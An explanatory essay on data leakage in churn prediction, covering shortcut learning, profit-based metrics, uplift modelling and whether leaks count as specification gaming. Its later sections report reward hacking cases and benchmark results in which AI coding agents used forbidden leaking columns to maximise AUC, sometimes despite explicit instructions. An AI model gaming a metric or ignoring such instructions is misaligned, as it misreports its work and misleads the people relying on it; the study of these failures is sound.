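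On the finished table, such a tree splits on the flag first, which raises accuracy from 90% to 98.6%. Splitting on usage next would not change any predictions, because both groups with a logged call are well above 50% and both groups without one are far below it. Since the second split would add no accuracy, the tree stops. The result is the flag-only model from the original example, with an AUC of 0.50 in deployment. Logistic regression and this tree are equally accurate on the finished table, but only the regression can still rank customers on the prediction date.

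The fitting penalty from logistic regression measures the leak's effect on the weaker feature more finely. On its own, "usage fell" lowers the total penalty over the 10,000 rows by 569 bits. Once the flag is in the model, adding "usage fell" lowers the penalty by only about 75 bits more. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) describes a similar effect called variable masking, in which a variable slightly weaker than another may never enter the tree, yet may become very relevant if someone removes the stronger one.

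Whether those 75 bits are enough depends on how heavily the method penalises complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. It scores a model by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to record the labels given its predictions, and lower totals are better. An extra feature is worth including only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description. The saving grows with the number of rows, so with 100,000 subscribers "usage fell" would save about 750 bits instead of 75. In experiments on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, neural networks switched between features largely as this account predicts.

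Training on more customers could therefore lead the model to use "usage fell" again, but it wouldn't stop the model from using the flag. Marty and colleagues find that more data helps against a shortcut that is simple but predicts weakly. With enough data, though, their ideal learner uses whatever predicts best in training, including features that fail when conditions change. The flag is simple and also the strongest predictor in the table, so the model would rely on it however many customers were added.

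A tree with no penalty on extra splits can keep the ranking. It could split on usage on both sides of the flag, which would reproduce the four rows of the table. Gradient boosting would probably produce nearly the same scores. The ranking is lost when fitting stops as soon as the leak determines the yes-or-no answers.

It also disappears if the leak is perfect. If all 1,000 churners had called and no stayers had, the rows with an empty flag would contain no churners, whatever their usage. A model that scores each combination separately would then give everyone 0% in deployment. The logistic regression kept the legitimate signal only because 50 churners never called.

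### When the honest signal is harder to learn

"Usage fell" is an easy signal because it predicts churn by itself, whereas some legitimate signals predict it only in combination. At a phone company, for example, heavy users on the small plan might leave because of extra charges and light users on the large plan because they are overpaying, while customers whose plan suits their usage stay. If all four combinations of plan and usage are equally common, neither plan size nor usage predicts churn alone, but the two together do. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, or XOR.

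*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves results about a network that can learn either such a signal or a simple shortcut. Each row has d inputs, all either +1 or −1. The label is always the XOR of the first two inputs. The third is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a share λ of rows. The rest are random. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of fresh rows. Earlier work had shown how much training such a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

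With the shortcut present, about the same amount of training instead produces a network whose accuracy, as the number of inputs d grows, approaches 100% on rows where the shortcut is right and 0% on rows where it is wrong. The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the shortcut must become almost perfectly reliable as d grows.

The proof divides training into two main phases. At first the weights are tiny and random. The shortcut correlates with the label by itself, so every batch pushes its weights in a consistent direction and they grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but the steady push that starts their growth is about √d times smaller. By the end of this phase, the network predicts from the shortcut alone. In the second phase, the network already predicts most rows correctly and confidently, so those rows barely change the weights, as in *Gradient Starvation*.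 The rows where the shortcut is wrong could still correct the network, but there are too few of them, so the XOR weights almost stop growing.

Only the second phase depends on the shortcut being extremely reliable. When λ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs end differently. The shortcut's weights grow, overshoot and shrink, and some units then learn XOR. The network ends with separate groups of units for the two signals and never entirely drops the shortcut. For a single idealised unit, they calculate that the XOR signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when the shortcut is wrong in 10% of rows and 0.09 when it is wrong in 1%, so a more reliable shortcut delays the XOR signal more.

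The cancellation flag is wrong for 140 of the 10,000 subscribers, or 1.4%. That rate doesn't settle which case applies, because the theorem describes a limit as d grows, not a particular table. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks, artificial inputs and limited training. It doesn't rule out the network learning XOR with much longer training, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full proof for constant λ open.

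Li and colleagues seem to reach the opposite result. In their model, training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, while small batches favour core features. But they assume the network already has separate parts for the two kinds of feature, and in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations those parts form only when the shortcut is wrong often enough. The two analyses may describe different stages of training.

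Some evidence suggests that shortcuts displace genuine signals in larger networks too. For *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), Tsoy and Konstantinov trained image classifiers on photographs with an added cue, such as a small digit in the corner that nearly always matched the class. They then retrained some of the layers on clean images to see how much of the damage remained. The early layers mostly encoded the cue, while the deeper ones mostly lost features that would have worked on clean images. These results may not carry over to customer tables, where somebody has usually worked out the useful features in advance and the network has less to learn.

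Greedy trees can miss an XOR signal even without a leak. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) proves that a greedy tree can split on a column of pure noise instead of either of the two columns that matter, because neither helps until the tree has split on both. Looking two splits ahead solves this. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a similar failure for combinations of many greedy trees, unless the number of rows is exponentially large in the number of columns. So if a tree fitted to a leaky table misses an XOR signal, the leak may not be the cause. In practice, greedy fitting usually reduces accuracy only modestly. Babbar and colleagues cite comparisons on real datasets in which greedy trees were on average one or two percentage points less accurate than the best possible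 trees.

### Whether the learner is to blame

The main objection to this view is that the model got the right answer, so it seems odd to call its use of the flag a fault in the learner. In the finished table, a customer with an empty flag and falling usage did have a 2.5% chance of having left. A method that ignored the flag would have done worse at the task the analysts set, and an ideal statistician with unlimited data would also have used the flag.

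In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) accept that the best possible predictor for the training data uses shortcuts that add information, and that standard training aims at that predictor. Under Tanaka and colleagues' first condition, the spurious part adds information in training, so the best estimate of the probability must use it. An ideal learner would therefore also do everything their definition calls shortcut learning.

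Puli and colleagues consider a different situation, in which a legitimate feature already determines the label and the shortcut adds no information. An ideal learner would ignore the shortcut, but ordinary training may not. They generated 1,000 rows with 300 inputs. One input always equalled the label. The shortcut input was ten times larger in scale and matched the label in 90% of the training rows but only 10% of the test rows. The rest were noise. Plain logistic regression classified every training row correctly but got fewer than 40% of the test rows right, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

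This happens because gradient descent tends towards small weights when many sets of weights fit the training rows perfectly. The large-scale shortcut needs only a small weight to classify 90% of the rows, and the model can memorise the others from the noise. Linear models were nearly unbiased in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, so knowing that a model is linear isn't enough to tell whether it will favour a shortcut. Puli and colleagues then changed the penalty to favour equally confident predictions on every row. They proved that in this setting, with fewer inputs than rows, a linear model that is equally confident on every row relies only on the legitimate feature. Changing the learner solved the problem without changing the data, so it is fair to blame the learner here.

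The XOR theorem is an example of this second situation. The first two inputs fully determine the label, so the shortcut adds no information once they are known, and Tanaka and colleagues' definition doesn't cover it.

Churn is nearly always a case of the first kind. Legitimate features rarely come close to determining who will leave. Half the churners in the example had no fall in usage, and even Han and colleagues' careful model of KKBox subscribers had an AUC of 0.901. A record of what customers did afterwards will almost always add information to features like these, and any method that fits the table well will use it. The learner's biases therefore can't be the main reason the model relies on the cancellation flag.

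They do affect how much damage the flag does, as the regression and the tree show. Ordinary tuning doesn't lead to the less harmful option, however. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They proved that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where increasing it further increases reliance on the spurious feature, so an analyst who wanted less reliance would have to accept a worse test score.

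Geirhos and colleagues write that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently", and that somebody has to supply assumptions about which patterns will last. They don't claim that a better algorithm could work out the intended rule unaided. For the churn model, supplying an assumption could mean deleting the flag and retraining, although the new model may find a proxy for it. If the analysts supply none and choose the model with the best test score, they will choose one that uses the flag.

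## The view that accuracy is the wrong measure of success

Critics of accuracy as the measure of success say that even if the analysts have rebuilt the table, found no leaks and fitted a sound model, the model may still be a poor guide to which customers to contact. The company wants to keep customers at a profit, but the analysts chose the model for how well it predicts who leaves.

The first objection to accuracy is that it gives a wasted offer and a lost customer the same weight, as the 10,000-subscriber example showed. The second is that even a measure that accounts for these costs can ignore whether an offer changes what a customer does. In *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification*, Verbeke, Olaya and colleagues (2020) treat accounting for costs as an extension of ordinary classification, but call accounting for effects "a paradigm shift".

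### Counting what errors cost

Glady, Baesens and Croux (2006), in *Modeling Churn Using Customer Lifetime Value*, concluded that standard accuracy measures need revising because businesses care about profit. Verbraken, Verbeke and Baesens (2013), in *A Novel Profit Maximizing Metric for Measuring Classification Performance of Customer Churn*, proposed replacing them with expected maximum profit (EMP), which is the campaign profit per customer at the best cutoff, averaged over the possible rates at which churners accept the offer, weighted by their probability.

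Höppner, Stripling and colleagues (2017), in *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction*, set out the calculation. The company contacts everyone who scores above a cutoff. Each contact costs f and each offer d, a customer who stays is worth V, and a churner accepts the offer with probability γ. The profit is then

(churners contacted) × [γ(V − d) − f] − (stayers contacted) × (d + f).

Stayers cost the full amount because they take the discount without needing it. The usual values for phone companies are V = 200, d = 10 and f = 1. A company rarely knows γ in advance, so EMP treats it as random, with a Beta distribution whose mean is 30%. It finds the most profitable cutoff for each possible γ, then averages the resulting profits. Polas stresses that the values are conventional defaults and that EMP is a modelled profit, which nobody has measured in a real campaign.

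At 30% acceptance, a contacted churner is worth 0.3 × 190 − 1 = 56 on average, and a contacted stayer costs 11. Contacting a customer pays if the churn probability is above 11 / (56 + 11), or 16.4%.

Missing a churner is therefore about five times as expensive as wasting a contact. Accuracy implicitly uses a 50% threshold, which would be right only if each customer were worth 50. For a customer worth 1,000, the threshold would be 3.6%. *e-Profits* (2025) objects to EMP's single customer value for this reason and gives each customer their own.

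The 10,000-subscriber example looks like this when measured in profit:

| Who gets an offer | Churners contacted | Stayers contacted | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation flag, on the finished table | 950 | 90 | 98.6% | 52,210 |
| Cancellation flag, on the prediction date | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| "Usage fell", on the prediction date | 500 | 1,000 | 85% | 17,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | −43,000 |

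On the prediction date, profit ranks the two models correctly, whereas accuracy ranked them in the wrong order. EMP averages profit over γ, which adds only about 40 to the 17,000 profit of the model without the leaky feature, so its EMP is about 1.70 per subscriber.

But measuring profit instead of accuracy doesn't reveal the leak. On the finished table, the leaky model's estimated profit is three times that of the model without the leak, so a manager who replaced accuracy with expected maximum profit (EMP) and changed nothing else would still choose the leaky model. The case for EMP applies to choosing between models that have no leaks.

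AUC is a competing measure that needs no threshold, so the complaint about 50% doesn't apply to it. However, Höppner and colleagues cite a proof that AUC implicitly assumes error costs that differ from one model to the next, although the actual costs depend on the business. They also report that Verbraken and colleagues found large disagreements between AUC and EMP, and that choosing models by AUC sacrificed profit. For example, a hypothetical rival model flags only 400 of the 10,000 subscribers, of whom 350 leave, and can't tell the rest apart. Its AUC is 0.67, below the 0.69 of "usage fell", but it earns more, at 19,050. "Usage fell" has the higher AUC because it ranks many customers whom the rival misses, but reaching them means paying for many wasted offers.

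EMP also gives the number of customers to contact, which companies often set by habit. With the "usage fell" model, contacting the top 15% of subscribers would earn 17,000, compared with about 11,300 for the top 10% and about 6,400 for the top 30%.

One weakness of EMP is that it uses only the ranking. The regression that combined the flag with "usage fell" would earn the same 17,000 at its best cutoff, even though its probabilities are far too low to use with a 16.4% threshold. Polas found a milder version of this problem in data from the phone operator Orange. One model's probabilities were too low, and a campaign that relied on them lost 15.7% of the attainable profit until Polas recalibrated them.

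### What the offer changes

EMP assumes that every churner is equally likely to accept. If that were true, the customers most likely to leave would always be the best ones to contact, and the only remaining problem would be predicting risk well. Johannes Haupt, who gives the same formula on a personal website, says it made intuitive sense for a long time but is hard to reconcile with thinking about what the offer causes.

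The causal quantity is uplift, the change in a customer's probability of staying that is caused by the retention offer. It equals the probability of leaving without the offer minus the probability of leaving with it. Verhelst, Petit and colleagues (2023), in *Uplift vs. predictive modeling*, describe the four kinds of customer behind it:

- A sure thing stays with or without the offer.
- A lost cause leaves with or without it.
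- A persuadable stays only if contacted.
- A do-not-disturb leaves only if contacted.

A group's uplift is its share of persuadables minus its share of do-not-disturbs. A company can't be certain of any customer's type, because it sees what the customer does with the offer or without it, never both. *Customer Retention and Churn Interventions*, a teaching notebook, simulates 80,000 customers whose types are known. Of these, 87.0% would stay anyway, 7.5% would leave anyway, 5.4% could be saved and 0.07% would leave because of the contact. Those shares follow from the notebook's assumptions, but they illustrate how few customers a campaign may have to find.

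The table covers three hypothetical groups of 1,000 customers. Each contact costs 11, and each customer saved is worth 200. The last column gives the profit the EMP formula would forecast from churn risk alone, at 30% acceptance.

| Group | Churn without offer | Churn with offer | Customers saved | Actual profit | Forecast profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50% | 48% | 20 | −7,000 | 22,500 |
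| Medium risk | 20% | 10% | 100 | 9,000 | 2,400 |
| Low risk | 5% | 8% | −30 | −17,000 | −7,650 |

A model that predicted risk perfectly would rank the high-risk group first. A company with a budget for 1,000 contacts would contact only that group and lose 7,000. With no budget limit, a company that contacted everyone with a risk above 16.4% would also reach the medium-risk group and earn a total of 2,000, against a forecast of 24,900. More accurate risk estimates wouldn't help, because these are already exact. The forecast is wrong because the offer persuades only 4% of the churners in the high-risk group but half of those in the medium-risk group.

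An offer pays for itself when uplift times customer value covers the cost, which here requires an uplift of at least 5.5 percentage points. Only the medium-risk group qualifies. Charging the full 11 for every contact slightly overstates the cost, because a customer who leaves anyway doesn't use the discount. If the 10 for the discount is charged only for customers who stay, the three profits become −2,200, 10,000 and −16,200, and the decision is the same.

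People in the business have long reported cases like the low-risk group. Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007) describes retention programmes that raised churn overall, and argues that some could become profitable if companies targeted different customers. *ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (Shteingart, Parush and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this can happen when a customer is already thinking of cancelling and the contact prompts them to do it.

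Shteingart and colleagues also warn against judging a retention team by the share of contacted customers who stay, because this rewards contacting customers who would stay anyway. In the example, that share is 52% in the high-risk group, 90% in the medium-risk group and 92% in the low-risk group, so the team would score best by contacting low-risk customers, even though the offer makes them more likely to leave.

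Devriendt, Berrevoets and Verbeke (2021) argue that businesses should stop predicting customer churn and start using uplift models. A churn model estimates how likely a customer is to leave without an offer. Even an accurate one doesn't estimate how likely the customer is to leave with an offer, and the campaign's profit depends on the difference. An uplift model estimates both. The simplest version fits one model to customers who received the offer and another to customers who didn't, then subtracts one prediction from the other.

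Devriendt and colleagues conceded that earlier research hadn't shown uplift models to be better in practice. Few studies had compared the two approaches directly, and they had used measures that couldn't be compared with each other. So Devriendt and colleagues devised a maximum profit measure for uplift models, and in their own case study the uplift models won. Verbeke and colleagues restate the formula behind the measure, which simplifies to a profit per contacted customer of

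(churn rate without offer − churn rate with offer) × V − f − (share who stay with offer) × d.

To apply it, the analysts rank all customers by score and consider those above a cutoff. Within that group, they measure the churn rate separately for customers who received the offer and those who didn't, then choose the cutoff that gives the highest total. This replaces EMP's assumed acceptance rate with a measured effect. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* applies the idea when fitting the model, using a penalty that depends on how much profit each error loses.

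### Predictions that change their own test

A model's predictions are also hard to check once a company acts on them, because retention offers change who leaves. Suppose a company that has never made such offers sends them to the 1,500 subscribers whose usage fell, 500 of whom would otherwise leave. The other 8,500 get no offer, and 500 of them leave, as they would have without the campaign.

| What the offer does | Leavers among the 1,500 | AUC afterwards |
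|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 0.69 |
| Keeps 150 customers | 350 | 0.64 |
| Drives away 150 more | 650 | 0.73 |

The successful campaign makes the model look less accurate, because some of the people the model correctly flagged as likely to leave have stayed. An analyst who monitored AUC would prefer the harmful campaign, because it makes the model look more accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove this for medical models with a single yes-or-no feature. If nobody received treatment before and high-risk patients now do, a rise in AUC means that the new policy did harm and a fall means that it helped. The result assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. The direction reverses in some other settings, such as when everyone received treatment before and only high-risk patients do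 now.

Their main example is a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from patients who would have benefited, and they die sooner, which makes the model better at separating long survivors from short ones than it was before.

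Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual rates, is no better a measure of success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either people received the same treatment as before or the treatment had no effect on those for whom it changed. In the subscriber example, the model predicts a 33.3% chance of leaving for customers whose usage fell. If exactly a third of them still leave after the campaign, the offers had no effect on how many left.

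Refitting the model on the new records makes the problem worse. Suppose the offer keeps 300 of the 500. Only 13.3% of the customers whose usage fell then leave, which is below the 16.4% threshold. A model refitted on that month would score these customers as not worth contacting, so the company would stop making them offers and they would start leaving again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the opposite feedback loop. Doctors deny a form of life support to patients with low predicted survival, those patients then do worse, and nobody notices if the treatment has meanwhile improved enough to save them.

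van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend reading success or failure from the change in AUC, except to look for harm when somebody has already deployed a model without a proper trial. They would rather give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and compare how the patients do. A subscription company could do the same with its retention teams, or leave a random part of each contact list alone.

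### Why a leak makes this worse

Customers who have phoned to cancel are the easiest to predict but often the hardest to keep, because most of them, like the subscriber who gave notice on 30 May, have already decided to leave. Analysts who select features purely for predictive strength therefore tend to build models that flag customers who are unlikely to stay, and leaky features are the most extreme example of this.

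There is little evidence on how much harder these customers are to keep. The best figure comes from Churney, which sells churn software. Its *Predicting churn* reports that in Churney's own tests, the same discount could be less than half as effective after a customer tried to cancel as before. The 52,210 projected for the leaky model assumes that 30% of the churners who called would accept an offer. At 15%, the projection falls to about 25,100. That is still more than "usage fell" earns, so it may well be worth making an offer to people who call. But the company doesn't need a model to find them, because they have already called.

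Switching to an uplift model doesn't remove the leak and can make it harder to see. Suppose the company gives the offer to a random half of its subscribers, and the offer works by making people content enough that they never call to cancel. The analysts then fit one model to each half and leave the cancellation flag in both. Nearly all subscribers who called left and nearly all who didn't call stayed, with or without the offer, so subtracting one model's predictions from the other's gives an estimated uplift close to zero for everyone. The offer reduced the number of calls, but the subtraction compares callers with callers and non-callers with non-callers, so it misses the offer's whole effect. Like a churn model, an uplift model needs features recorded no later than the prediction date.

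### What it takes to measure uplift

Defenders of churn prediction reply that uplift may be the right quantity but is much harder to estimate. A churn model needs only records of who left, while an uplift model needs data on customers who got the offer and comparable customers who didn't. The reliable way to get comparable groups is to choose at random who gets the offer.

Ordinary campaign records are a poor substitute. Companies usually contact the customers they think are most likely to leave, so contacted customers may leave more often even if the offer helps. Analysts can correct for this, but Shteingart and colleagues say the records must include everything that influenced both the choice of whom to contact and the outcome. Every kind of customer must also have had some chance of being contacted and some of being left alone. If the company has always contacted everyone whose usage fell,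 its records contain no uncontacted customers of that kind for comparison.

Even with a randomised campaign, uplift is a difference between two estimates, and the errors in both add up. Suppose the company offers the discount to a random 500 of the 1,000 customers in each group from the earlier example. In the high-risk group, the true uplift is 2 percentage points, but the standard error of the estimate is about 3.2 points, so the company couldn't tell whether the offer works. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 10,000 customers. The effect is easier to detect in the medium-risk group, where the uplift is 10 points and the standard error is 2.2.

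Real campaigns have the same difficulty. Belbahri, Murua and colleagues (2019), in *Qini-Based Uplift Regression*, analysed an insurer's randomised courtesy calls to home-insurance customers. Of the customers it called, 96.5% renewed, compared with 96.9% of those it didn't. They read this as some evidence that the calls did slight harm, but the gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The data cover 20,997 policies, but only 72 customers in the uncalled group cancelled, so any model of who leaves without a call has to learn from those 72.

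A biased but steady estimate can therefore work better than an unbiased but noisy one. Verhelst and colleagues tested this by simulation. In one set of runs, they fitted churn and uplift models to 1,000 customers, of whom only about 40 had received the offer. Contacting the customers with the highest churn risk earned more than contacting those with the highest estimated uplift when the features were weak predictors of the outcome, but less when they were informative. In further simulations, targeting by churn risk also tended to do better when the offer was expensive, provided that the risk estimates were steady enough relative to the uplift estimates. The simulated customers all had the same value, which real customers do not, but weak features and few treated customers are common in churn work.

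How much this matters depends on how risk and uplift are related. If the riskiest customers are also the easiest to persuade, a churn model is a good substitute for an uplift model and has less noise. In the three-group example it is a very bad substitute, and the company couldn't learn that from churn records alone.

Finding out how each group responds to the discount may not cost much. Offering it to a random half of all three groups would save money in the medium-risk group and lose money in the other two, for an overall loss of 7,500. A later campaign aimed only at the medium-risk group would earn 9,000, so the company would recover the cost of the experiment the first time it used the result, as long as customers still responded in the same way.

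## The view that this is specification gaming

AI safety researchers study the general problem of aiming at the wrong measure, which they call specification gaming or reward hacking. The Google DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that researchers wanted to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned by trial and error to flip the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, since the learning algorithm worked properly. They add that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss.

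The leaky churn model looks similar. The company asked for a high test score to help it keep customers, and the model got that score by using a column that is empty in deployment. How far the comparison holds depends on which of the churn project's objectives counts as the stated one.

### Three objectives in one project

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the objective a designer has in mind from the one the designer writes down, and both from what the system turns out to do. They apply this to machine learning in general, including classifiers that minimise an error penalty. In churn prediction the written objective has two parts, so there are three objectives to compare:

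- The training loss is the total penalty that the fitting procedure minimises.
- The test score, such as AUC, is what the team uses to choose between fitted models.
- Retained revenue is what the company wants, and campaign profit is an estimate of it.

On the finished table, the leaky cancellation flag beats "usage fell" on the loss as well as on AUC. Predicting a 10% chance of leaving for every subscriber produces a total penalty of 4,690 bits, which the flag cuts to 888 and "usage fell" only to 4,121. The loss and the test score disagree only if the team tests the fitted model on data as of the prediction date, where the flag can't rank anyone.

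The company eventually notices the gap between the test score and revenue. The leaky model shows a high projected profit on the finished table but earns nothing in deployment.

Adding the flag can lower both the model's loss and the company's revenue, even when the model also has a legitimate feature. In a regression on "usage fell", adding the flag cuts the loss from 4,121 bits to 813. But it also makes every score in deployment too low to justify an offer, so a company that uses the break-even threshold contacts no one and gives up the 17,000 it would have earned without the flag.

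### The case for the label

The definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require intent, so it can apply to a regression even though a regression doesn't look for loopholes. The team adds a second round of optimisation when it fits many models and keeps the one with the highest test score. If one candidate contains a strong leak, the team will probably choose it, even if nobody knows that the feature is leaky. A team that tries more columns is also more likely to include a leaky one.

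*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search using a simple program instead of people. The program used artificial hospital records to build a model that predicted, at admission, which patients would die in hospital. Three columns held information from after admission: length of stay, procedures, and complications. The program started with no features and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUC on validation data. In all ten runs it selected all three leaking columns, adding the first at about the third step on average. It chose the same leaks when a measure based on precision and recall replaced AUC.

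Krakovna and colleagues also use "task specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. In that sense, the churn team's specification includes the finished table. Applying a sensible formula to a table that includes June's cancellation calls is then a faulty specification, much like the Lego reward.

Rudner and Toner give a business example that uses supervised learning. Amazon trained a résumé-rating tool on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but it had trained the tool to find candidates who resembled its past hires. This is only a loose parallel to the churn model, because the churn label correctly records who left, whereas Amazon's data recorded whom it had hired rather than who was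 a strong candidate.

### Supervised cases in DeepMind's catalogue

If specification gaming covers fitted classifiers, DeepMind's list of cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, should include some. The list had around 60 entries in 2020. Nearly all of them concern game-playing agents, simulated robots or evolved programs, but two appear to describe classifiers that exploited a leak.

One entry in the catalogue describes neural networks that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The data came in alternating order, and according to the entry the networks learned nothing about the "input images". The catalogue cites *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), but the original experiment was rather different and studied how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018),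 a collection of researchers' anecdotes, explains what happened.

The networks controlled simulated agents that met one item at a time, decided whether to eat it, and received a reward or punishment for eating. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved the networks over many generations and changed which items were poisonous each time, so that every agent would have to learn which were safe during its own life. But food and poison always alternated, so the best networks ignored the items and used their most recent reward to alternate between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem. The case does involve a leak in the data, but these networks took actions and collected rewards rather than being fitted to labelled images.

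The other entry describes an evolved image classifier that inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. That would closely match the cancellation flag, but the catalogue's only source is a 2013 comment on the forum Hacker News.

The catalogue doesn't restrict the term "specification gaming" to agents. One entry with a published source describes CycleGAN, a network that turns aerial photographs into street maps and back. It encoded information about the photograph in the map in a form that people couldn't see. CycleGAN isn't a churn-style classifier, but like a regression, it was fitted by minimising a loss and doesn't act in any environment.

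What counts as specification gaming has also changed. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) reported that the list included a skin-cancer model that treated rulers in photographs as a sign of malignancy. A later version of the list has no such entry and links to a separate list for a different failure, goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which Krakovna co-wrote, classifies the ruler case as goal misgeneralisation.

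### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

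Critics of the term "specification gaming" can say the same about the churn model. They can argue that the penalty was sensible and every label was right, but the flag was filled in for training and empty in deployment. Shah and colleagues class several supervised shortcuts this way, including the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals. They don't require a system to desire a goal or represent one internally, so it doesn't matter that a fitted classifier seeks nothing. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious because they think it is hard in supervised learning to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability.

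Shah and colleagues do require the system to remain capable of the intended task, which they provisionally define as needing only quick tuning to do it well. The flag-only model fails this requirement because it has no other column to use, so no tuning could make it rank customers on the prediction date. The regression with both columns meets the requirement, since adding one constant corrects it. Even uncorrected, its scores accurately estimate how likely a customer is to leave if the whole month passes without a logged cancellation call. The regression is therefore a plausible case of goal misgeneralisation, whereas the flag-only model has stopped working.

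#### Rescoring the models on the prediction date

The team in the running example could test this more directly by keeping the two fitted single-feature models and scoring them on the data as it stood on the prediction date. If the leaky model then scores lower than the other, the scoring formula was sound and the problem was in the table.

| Measure | Flag, finished table | "Usage fell", finished table | Flag, prediction date | "Usage fell", prediction date |
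|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Total penalty in bits (lower is better) | 888 | 4,121 | 7,558 | 4,121 |
| Campaign profit | 52,210 | 17,000 | 0 | 17,000 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 85% | 90% | 85% |

The leaky model wins on AUC, penalty and profit when scored on the finished table, but loses on all three when scored on the data available on the prediction date. A team that chose by any of these had a reasonable metric and the wrong data. This counts against calling the failure specification gaming, unless the table is part of the specification. The leaky model still wins on accuracy with the prediction-date data, scoring 90% by predicting that nobody leaves. A team that chose by accuracy therefore had a bad metric as well, and would have chosen the leaky model even with the correct data.

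But goal misgeneralisation isn't a perfect fit either. Shah and colleagues trace it to feedback that is consistent with more than one goal. In CoinRun, an agent that pursued the coin would have earned the full reward in training, just like the agent that ran to the end. In the churn table, a model restricted to legitimate features can't score as well as one that uses the flag. Shah and colleagues say that in specification gaming, by contrast, the behaviour that scores best is itself undesirable, and the leaky model fits that description on the finished table.

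The difference affects which remedy works. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. If the churn team emptied the flag for a random 2% of subscribers, the flag's AUC would fall only from 0.97 to 0.96, and it would still be by far the best feature.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an intermediate case, in which language models exploit hidden correlations in their training environment even though the reward is correct. It distinguishes this from standard reward hacking and links it to shortcut learning.

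Whether a leak is specification gaming therefore depends mostly on whether the table counts as part of the specification. It reasonably does for the team's choice of model, because the team decided which table to score on. For the regression alone, calling the leak specification gaming adds little to saying that the regression fitted the data.

### AI agents that build the model

The label fits better when an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code, builds the predictive model. Bao and colleagues gave such agents the artificial hospital task, with increasingly strict instructions. The table shows how many of ten runs used a leaking column.

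| Instruction | DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6-astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Also expect an audit for leakage | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Revise the model after audit feedback | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

Bao and colleagues call the results in the top row objective misspecification, because nobody had told the agents when the prediction would take place. They consider only leaks that follow an explicit instruction to be close to specification gaming. Those leaks appear only in the August runs, for which the raw logs are unavailable. The samples are also small, so zero leaks in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, used no leaking column in a separate chat-based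 trial, with or without the instruction.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found that instructions helped much less. They gave seven agents tables with a planted shortcut, in three kinds of task:

- Many rows came from the same source, such as one user, so an agent could predict a test row by averaging that user's known outcomes.
- Test rows had near-copies in the training data with exactly the same outcome.
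- The labels were coin flips, so an agent could beat 50% only by luck or by fitting the particular test labels.

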